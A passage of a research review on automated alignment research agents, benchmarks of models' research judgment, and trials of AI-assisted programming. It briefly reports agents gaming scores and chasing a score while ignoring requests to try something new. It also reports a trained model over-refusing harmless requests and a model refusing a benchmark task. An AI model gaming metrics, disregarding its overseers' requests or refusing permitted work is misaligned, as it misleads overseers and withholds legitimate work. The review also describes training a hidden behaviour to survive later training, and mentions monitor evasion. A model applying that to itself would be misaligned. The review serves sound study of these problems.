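The benchmarks and target models differed from one failure to the next, so these figures can't show whether AARs do better where the literature is larger.

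For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the AARs never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also held up in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents conversations meant to bring out the bad behaviour and grades what happens.

These results depended on having several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also gave teams equally well-studied problems but scored each team on only one benchmark. One team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on its prompt-injection benchmark, but 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so on one of them the model got worse. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also found methods that hardly helped on other benchmarks.

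The check for side effects was fairly loose. A method failed only if general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following became clearly worse, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the reported methods made the models worse at following instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. In the revised paper, the researchers write that the methods "largely" preserve general abilities, a qualification missing from the earlier version.

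The choice of side effects to check also affected the result. In a week-long run, AARs had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring method reached 48 on a combined scale from 0 to 100, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored about 22. Without the check on refusals, the researchers would have selected a much less helpful model.

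Agents in these experiments sometimes gamed the score, and Chen and colleagues flagged and excluded 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 methods for this reason.

They also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, which is closer to what the plans for automated alignment require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training examples, and it tested more than 50 sets. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap in a Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. It contained about 2,400 examples, while the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

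This does not show that a few thousand examples could replace Anthropic's normal alignment training. Sonnet worked directly towards a good audit score on ten failures, and a released model can fail in many other ways. Anthropic notes, for example, that the study did not measure political bias.

### Comparison with experienced researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to work out an idea, which the research team then implemented and scored.

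People proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The AARs needed 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human idea closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic. The best human idea came much closer, and the AARs' best method beat it by only 20 per cent.

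The comparison was unequal because the AARs could run an experiment, find a problem and try again, while the people never saw how their ideas scored. An idea that damaged a model's arithmetic scored zero, though the person who proposed it might have quickly fixed the problem if they had known about it.

The AARs' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and some methods score well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas, given more time and resources.

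They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs search for methods and people refine the most promising ones. An AAR cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At that price a laboratory could search very widely, even after paying for GPUs.

Searching longer may bring smaller benefits than the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits for deception and prompt injection on methods from different parts of the ranking, and found nearly all the improvement between the bottom and the middle. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The audits covered only four methods per failure, so they cannot show whether progress had stopped, but they suggest that a laboratory should audit several good methods before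 it runs a longer search.

### How much the agents relied on published work

The AARs tended to use whichever approach dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others about reducing sycophancy with simple artificial data. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

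The agents did more than repeat the published recipes. Their best method for reducing sycophancy used activation steering, another published technique, to push the model's internal signals away from sycophancy while it wrote answers. The model then trained on those answers to behave the same way without steering.

Chen and colleagues tested how much such additions mattered by restricting the kinds of training the AARs could use. With ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed only 4.5 per cent of the sycophancy gap, although the AARs could construct the examples however they liked. The figure rose to 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4 per cent with no restrictions. These are single runs on one failure, but the differences are large. Much of the improvement seems to have come from combining published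 techniques.

The literature influenced which methods the AARs started with, but they also changed methods in response to experimental scores. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they began mostly with ordinary training on examples and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it performed better.

An earlier project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also used the 2023 sycophancy work, but as a baseline. Its agent starts from one example of unwanted behaviour and generates other requests that might provoke it, along with similar but harmless requests that should keep the model from becoming overcautious. The agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of examples and the training settings each time. The researchers tested it on sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak.

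On an outside benchmark, A3 reduced a model's rate of sycophancy from 68 to 42 per cent. Training the same model on the data from the 2023 paper made its sycophancy worse, but that comparison may be unfair to the older data because the researchers used settings they had selected for A3's examples. Still, A3 produced a useful training set from one example, so a shortage of examples of a failure need not stop an agent from fixing it. The result does not show that an agent can overcome a shortage of methods, because people designed A3's procedure and it used standard fine-tuning.

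Chen and colleagues tested the value of the literature more directly by removing parts of the sycophancy set-up. The table gives the best result from the first 150 scored methods in each run.

| Literature guide | Internet access | AARs could see each other's results | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

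In the runs without internet access, the result was 29.4 per cent with the literature guide and 20.7 per cent without it. This is weak evidence that the guide helped, because each row comes from one run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. The complete set-up also did worse than the one without internet access, though this may well be chance.

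Even a reliable difference would show only how much reading the literature during the project helps. Claude had very probably seen the 2023 sycophancy paper and many related ones in training, so the AARs without the guide still had precedent to draw on. Removing that precedent would require a model trained without those papers, as in Clymer's proposal to withhold everything written after 2020.

### Asking for unfamiliar ideas

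Agents might follow the literature because they cannot think of anything else, or because a known method is a sensible place to start. To look into this, Chen and colleagues had three Claude models search for earlier work and rate each idea from 1 to 100 on how different it was from published methods and how surprising it was. In the earlier version of their paper, human ideas averaged 45 for difference and 42 for surprise, while typical AAR ideas averaged 37 and 33, which made the AARs slightly more conventional. On this scale, a surprise rating in the forties means a sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious.

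The researchers then repeated two runs, allowing the AARs to test only ideas with a surprise rating above 60. This made the winning methods less conventional, but their effects on the models were mixed.

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the winning method, ordinary run | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise rating of the winning method, filtered run | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed, ordinary run | 23% | 41% |
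| Gap closed, filtered run | 34% | 41% |
| Petri audit of the filtered run's method | Less safe than the ordinary method | Much safer than the ordinary method |

The agents could therefore move away from the usual methods when they had to, at least according to a model judge. It was harder to know whether the unfamiliar methods were better, because the benchmarks alone were misleading about the novel method on both sycophancy and power seeking. On sycophancy, the novel method had the higher benchmark score but was only slightly safer than the untrained model in the audit. On power seeking, the benchmarks showed no difference between two methods, but the audit found a clear one.

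### Starting from a person's idea

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Each group had 30 runs. In the first group, each run received one idea, with instructions to implement it faithfully before changing it or trying something else. Agents in both groups could read the literature guide, so the experiment tested whether a person needed to choose the starting point, not whether human ideas are useful in general.

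Giving five AARs five different human ideas made no difference either. In repeated runs on jailbreaks, these teams tried more kinds of method at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Each team then settled largely on one approach, as the teams without human ideas did.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that different starting directions helped a lot. One likely reason is that their directions were vague and left the agents to work out the details, whereas the human ideas were complete plans. Their development runs also suggested that broad directions work better than specific ideas. But they compared only two teams, on a different problem, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

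Anthropic also suggests that agents may need only enough diversity, not research taste, because they could run so many cheap experiments that they find what a researcher with excellent taste would have chosen. This can work when a good scoring method can be used to identify the best idea afterwards. It is less promising when each experiment is expensive, because somebody must then pick the idea in advance. A benchmark called TASTE directly tests the ability to do this.

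People contributed more when the task was to create a benchmark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes experiments in which humans were still pivotal to this work, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because people had already selected the benchmarks given to their AARs. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to confirm that it measured the intended behaviour. The AARs did not need a person to suggest a method, partly because people had already decided what counted as success.

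### Beyond problems with a good score

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is "already practical" for problems with a measurable outcome. Anthropic describes the problem they studied as "unusually well-suited to automation" and cautions that the result does not mean that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues think that automating work on well-characterised failures may soon be practical, and that AARs might not need guidance from experienced researchers.

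They restrict this to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each fix would take far longer than the 30 minutes of training in this study. The researchers did not test whether their fixes last when a model is trained further on other tasks. They also did not cover tasks that are hard to supervise, on which Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to contain systematic errors that nobody notices.

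Wen and colleagues hope that work on measurable problems can lead to progress on problems that aren't measurable. If agents found a way to learn from weak supervision that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to evaluate research that has no score. The production trial suggests that the agents have not found such a method yet. Their records may be useful sooner. AARs log every attempt, including the failures that published papers leave out, and later agents could search those logs or train on them. This would supply some of the precedent that alignment research lacks.

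People still have to understand what the agents produce. Wen and colleagues report that checking their agents' solutions took far less time than thinking of them would have. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes more trouble. The team ran groups of four to six Claude agents, which submitted a couple of hundred results per run, often in very dense jargon. A researcher who knew one of the projects well thought its run had gone smoothly, but the team found problems when it questioned the agents. Time spent on such checking reduces the speed-up from automation.

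In the Arcadia team's most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. Their first methods reached the maximum score, so the score stopped being useful almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. A second team given the same task did much the same. At least on this problem, agents could devise a useful measure of success without a person's help.

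The agents did worst on an open-ended writing task, in which they had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and present it in a blog post for language models to judge. The post barely changed over about 150 submissions. The agents focused on their scores and largely ignored requests to try something new.

Either the lack of precedent or the lack of a reliable judge could explain the failure on this task. One agent's behaviour points towards the judging, because the agent was able to start the research. After restarting with an empty context, it began to collect and analyse data from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the field, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. The Arcadia team add that asking for evidence on only one side of the question may have encouraged the agents to behave badly.

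The team ran the task twice, with two different Claude models. Both times, without anyone suggesting it, the agents used as their main evidence a calculation of how much Claude had contributed to writing Inspect, a software framework for testing AI systems. Agents can evidently converge on an idea even when there is no well-known paper to copy, so a laboratory that repeats a run and gets the same answer should not count the second result as independent confirmation.

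## Tests of whether models can choose and judge research

In Anthropic's experiments, people chose the problems the agents worked on and built the scores. Someone still has to decide which problems and proposals deserve the effort, often before there are any results. Several recent benchmarks test this judgment. Models do poorly on most of them, but on one the best model does better than human experts.

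### Choosing between safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. From each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. One was to measure whether a model that knows a monitoring system's rules can evade it more easily when it can also observe details such as delays.

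Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals for the benchmark only if one researcher's revised scores were at least two points apart and that researcher had strong confidence in both. They also allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. In each pair, a model has to prefer the proposal that the researcher scored higher.

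For comparison, Baig and colleagues checked the same preferences against scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion. Those scores agreed with the preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the worst about 41 per cent.

With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that guesses will score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of

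√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points. Fable 5 was just under two standard errors above chance. Even that overstates the evidence, because many pairs share a proposal and so do not count as 92 separate tests. Fable 5 was also the best of many models. If 19 models all guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60 per cent on average.

Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48 per cent at the lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at the highest, which is some evidence that it was not just lucky. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, but both tests used the same 92 pairs, so the second result adds little evidence.

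Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests evidently does not guarantee agreement with these researchers.

Some of the failures may have a simple cause. The models often chose the proposal that better answered its question, although the scoring guide, which was the same for people and models, included an instruction not to focus on this. According to Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same set-up, it got only about one in four right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. A laboratory could correct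 the habit of favouring better answers by changing the prompt, but a real lack of judgment would be much harder to fix.

### How much the experts agree

The 77 per cent figure describes choices on which researchers were likely to agree. Across all proposals for the same question, their first scores agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and was higher still when the two scores were far apart.

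A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that every researcher finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77 per cent implies that *q* is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the benchmark's answers about 87 per cent of the time. Agreement of 53 per cent implies that *q* is about 0.62, so if Baig and colleagues had used every first impression as an answer, a perfect judge would have scored only about 62 per cent, and nobody could have distinguished it from Fable 5.

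However, the researchers may judge proposals by different standards. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 23 per cent of cases, the researchers disagreed about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A larger literature might settle some of the disputes about facts, but not those about how much novelty is worth.

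Readers of the study objected that the researchers could revise their scores after talking to a colleague, while the models had no discussion. A member of the research team replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked. Readers also objected that neither people nor models had enough time. Each researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for five questions, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens of reasoning and apparently could not search the web. A laboratory would take longer to decide how to spend four months, so the benchmark mostly compares first impressions.

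### Guessing what researchers did next

Another way to get an answer key is to hide the experiments researchers ran and see whether a model proposes them. An exploratory experiment in August 2026 tried this with four recent alignment papers. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each paper into a main finding and supporting findings, then removed everything but the main finding. Seven models could each propose up to 64 experiments to fill in what was missing. A proposal counted as a match if it varied the same thing or built the same control as a hidden experiment, even if the model predicted the opposite result.

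Together, the models recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper, 10 of 12 from another and seven of nine from a third, but only two of seven from the fourth. Larger models did no better. On each of the four papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered at least as many findings on average as Fable 5, though the differences were within the noise.

The models did worst on a paper about misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Five of its seven hidden findings concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad examples while telling it to behave badly, so that it is less likely to misbehave without that instruction. Showing the models the first of these findings did little to help them guess the rest. The models may have lacked the judgment to see why the technique mattered, or the authors may have picked one good case study out of several. In that case a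 human expert could have missed it too, but the test included no human comparison.

The author and a reader also disagreed about whether some models had memorised the papers. The first version of the results listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out two months after Haiku did. That version relied on asking the models whether they recognised the text, and the author later suggested that the weaker ones had answered yes by mistake. In a new check, the models tried to name each paper's authors from its title. Three of them named four of the five authors of the hardest paper, probably because the same people had written a well-known earlier one. So these models had learned about the earlier work, or at least who wrote it, but still could not predict its sequel. The reader thought it would be better to ask for details of each paper, but both agreed that memory had probably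 not produced the results. The reader was more worried about the small number of papers and about whether better prompts would have improved the models' performance.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on a far larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, and the researchers compared them with what the same four research communities published in 2026. The models' proposals matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In both experiments, a good idea that nobody happened to pursue lowers a model's score.

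Citation counts can serve as an answer key because they at least separate influential work from the rest. An earlier test used 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models, ranked by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models read a short description of each paper's core idea and chose between two papers at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the ranking with every prompt, and longer descriptions of the methods did not help much. When Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match.

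Citations are a poor measure of quality because well-known authors and fashionable topics also attract them, and the models were not given the authors' names or information about which topics later became fashionable. A person might have done no better. But a shortage of text is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because reinforcement learning has a very large literature and the papers were more than a year old when these models came out, so the training data may well have included them.

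### Spotting flawed plans

Rejecting a plan that cannot work may be easier than choosing the best of several good ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell from a plan whether its experiments would properly test its hypothesis. A plan might fail, for example, because it compares a new method with a weak baseline or some test data has leaked into the training data.

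Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed, and left out those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, without the results. The final set contains 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

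With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved 74 per cent of the unsound proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20 per cent of the unsound proposals, but they also rejected most of the sound ones.

| | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
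| Average of the two | 58.9% | 58.2% |

A model that approved everything, or rejected everything, would score 50 per cent on the last row. The strict prompt therefore made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling the two kinds apart. GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary prompt, averaging about 70 per cent, but with the strict one it rejected all 1,099 proposals. A laboratory could not rely on either prompt to choose which of an agent's thousand ideas to run. If half the ideas were unsound, about 45 per cent of those that passed the ordinary prompt would still be unsound.

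This benchmark's weak point is its labels. The reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so they may have marked down a reasonable plan because its authors carried it out badly. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and the disagreement among Baig and colleagues' researchers suggests that a second would often have judged it differently. The models tested, of which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the strongest, are also older than those that do best on other tests.

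### Judgment with results to learn from

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) let models run a series of experiments and measured how well they chose each one, whereas all of the tests above had models judge ideas without seeing the results of trying them. Its eight tasks cover ordinary AI development work, such as selecting training data, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that solutions don't enter models' training data.

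The test separates judgment from programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model reads the report and decides what to try next. It can see its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees. Each attempt may use 40 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU.

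The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same coding agent and the same budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about their field beforehand. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted. The comparison uses a compute multiplier:

GPU hours the expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

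If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 over seven tasks, having refused to do the eighth. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because the multipliers varied a lot between tasks. The whole interval is above 1, so Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the experts on work of this kind. It also cost less, at $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for the experts.

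The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months on Jaffe and Sherburn's scale. The models have mainly become quicker at reaching results that an expert could also reach.

The models work somewhat differently from the experts. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest people began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. This weakness in judging evidence matters more in alignment, where someone might release a model because of a small improvement on a safety test.

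The tasks did not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how much they added to published work. None contained a component missing from the literature, but neither did the experts' solutions. Of these, 20 per cent followed an existing recipe, 72 per cent combined published components, and 8 per cent changed one of them. Combining published components was enough to do well, as it was for Wen and colleagues' agents.

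TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can choose a problem, which may be harder for them than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

### Precedent, feedback or disagreement

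Scarce precedent cannot fully explain the low scores. Machine learning has an enormous literature, and ICLR publishes its reviews, so models have had many chances to learn how experts judge papers in the field, but they still approved most of the unsound plans. Models also had trouble choosing questions in political science, which is much older than alignment.

Alignment's smaller literature might make models' judgment even worse, but none of these benchmarks can measure by how much. To find out, someone would have to repeat Baig and colleagues' procedure in a mature field and compare the scores. In the closest test so far, Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments. This helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5, which suggests that a lack of examples wasn't their only problem. The models' explanations suggest that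 they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would help little with a new kind of proposal.

Missing feedback better explains the contrast between the safety proposals and the experimental tasks. A researcher who can run an experiment may start with a mediocre idea, see that it fails and replace it, while a model choosing between two written proposals can't revise its choice. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The proposal benchmark measures whether a model agrees with a person, and it includes the choice of a problem, while the experimental benchmark measures whether a model's method works on a problem it is given.

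Jaffe and Sherburn made a cleaner comparison by changing the feedback and keeping the tasks the same. On four tasks, they stopped telling the model how they calculated the score and removed the data and running scores it had used to check its progress. The table gives the compute multipliers.

| Model | With scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

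Both models' efficiency fell by about half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had the scores, so the right-hand column also understates how well the models would compare with people working without scores.

The models could still run experiments, and in almost every attempt they built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data were often a poor predictor of the final score. A stronger model may therefore be able to make up for some of the missing feedback. But in these tasks it only had to guess what sort of data the hidden test used, whereas an alignment researcher asking about a future system has no such data to look for.

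Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested them on 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, showing them the scores of the experiments that came before each one. By late 2026, the models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. Such predictions are a form of judging research in advance, but the earlier scores helped the models considerably.

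Disagreement among experts limits what the safety benchmark can measure, but it does not explain all of the models' errors. On the chosen pairs, other researchers still matched the answers 77 per cent of the time, 17 points more often than Fable 5. That gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is better established than Fable 5's lead over random guessing. It probably matters less for cheap, easily scored experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, where starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

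Running the 50 proposals in the safety benchmark would show whose preferences were the better guide. The agents that already run alignment experiments could do some of this work, and researchers could then compare the results with people's and models' predictions. Researchers would still have to agree on which results were worth having, and differing views on this were one of the most common reasons they disagreed about the proposals.

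## Trials, surveys and publication records of people working with AI

Benchmarks test what models can do, but most researchers still work with AI systems instead of handing them whole projects. Measuring how much faster this makes researchers requires comparing similar work done with and without AI. The most careful trials of this kind have studied programmers, whose work resembles the coding that takes up much of an experimental alignment researcher's week.

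### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code.

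Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a function that split text into sentences incorrectly. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers described their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose easier ones after learning that they would have AI.

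The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer with AI. On a task that needed 100 minutes without AI, they would have expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting savings of 39 and 38 per cent.

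Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the changes and solved it by hand. The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping.

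The models in this trial are now far out of date, so its 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to current tools. The trial is still useful because it compares people's beliefs with measurements and provides evidence on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Familiar to the person or familiar to the model

In the second half of the trial, developers also rated how much experience they had with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since each group contained few tasks. Some developers' comments are consistent with it. One developer, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer records changes to code), thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an agent could not do better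 than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

The ratings measured how unfamiliar a task was to the developer, not how little precedent it had in the model's training data, so this pattern doesn't show that AI helps most with unprecedented work. Programmers have written a great deal about Git hooks, so the training data probably included plenty of precedent for that task, even though it was new to the developer. The maintainer of the specialised code knew it well, but the training data probably contained little like it. The pattern therefore fits a simpler explanation, that AI helps most when its training data covers something the person doesn't know. AI may help less with a new kind of alignment experiment, where the person may know little and the training data may contain little that is relevant.

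*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot finished 56 per cent faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task probably resembles a lot of material in the training data. It was also small and self-contained and came with automatic tests, so the programmers did not face scarce precedent, difficult checking or missing context.

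Missing context mattered in METR's trial. Developers complained that the AI behaved like a new contributor who did not know where in the code to make a change. One explained that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case in older data, which the model had no information about. Training on more published code from other projects would not have supplied that information. A research team's private codebase is likely to contain many such lines.

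### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when better tools were available. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

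METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. In a survey, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it cuts the developer's total time by a quarter. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect.

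Some developers had already done this in the first trial. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and leaving out large, open-ended projects because they were harder to describe as neat tasks. Research on a new question is more like those projects than like a two-hour repair.

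The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip required them to do without AI. METR thinks AI probably made developers faster by early 2026, and by more than its estimates suggest, but the data provide very little information about how much more.

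METR may run shorter trials with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from withholding the work that AI helps with most. But outsiders can only do fixed tasks that need little local knowledge, so such a trial would tend not to measure the effect of missing context, which mattered in 2025.

### What staff report about their own work

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and it made them 50 per cent more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 per cent.

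The comparison with the previous year depends on memory, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff how much of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier, in bands 20 percentage points wide. It also asked for their names, so they were telling their employer how useful they found its product. Anthropic has some supporting evidence, since the code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67 per cent when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But that number can also rise if people split the same work into smaller changes.

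The staff mostly gave Claude tasks that were self-contained, boring or easy to check. They reported the smallest gains in design and planning, and kept for themselves the decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. One described a "cold start problem", in which explaining everything they knew about the team's code would take longer than doing the task themselves. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

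These answers suggest that AI helps people less when its work is hard to check or when it lacks context. They are only weak evidence against the idea that scarce precedent also limits its help, because scarce precedent is much harder for users to notice. Someone who spends an afternoon checking Claude's work knows that checking is slow, but can't see how many similar examples were in the training data.

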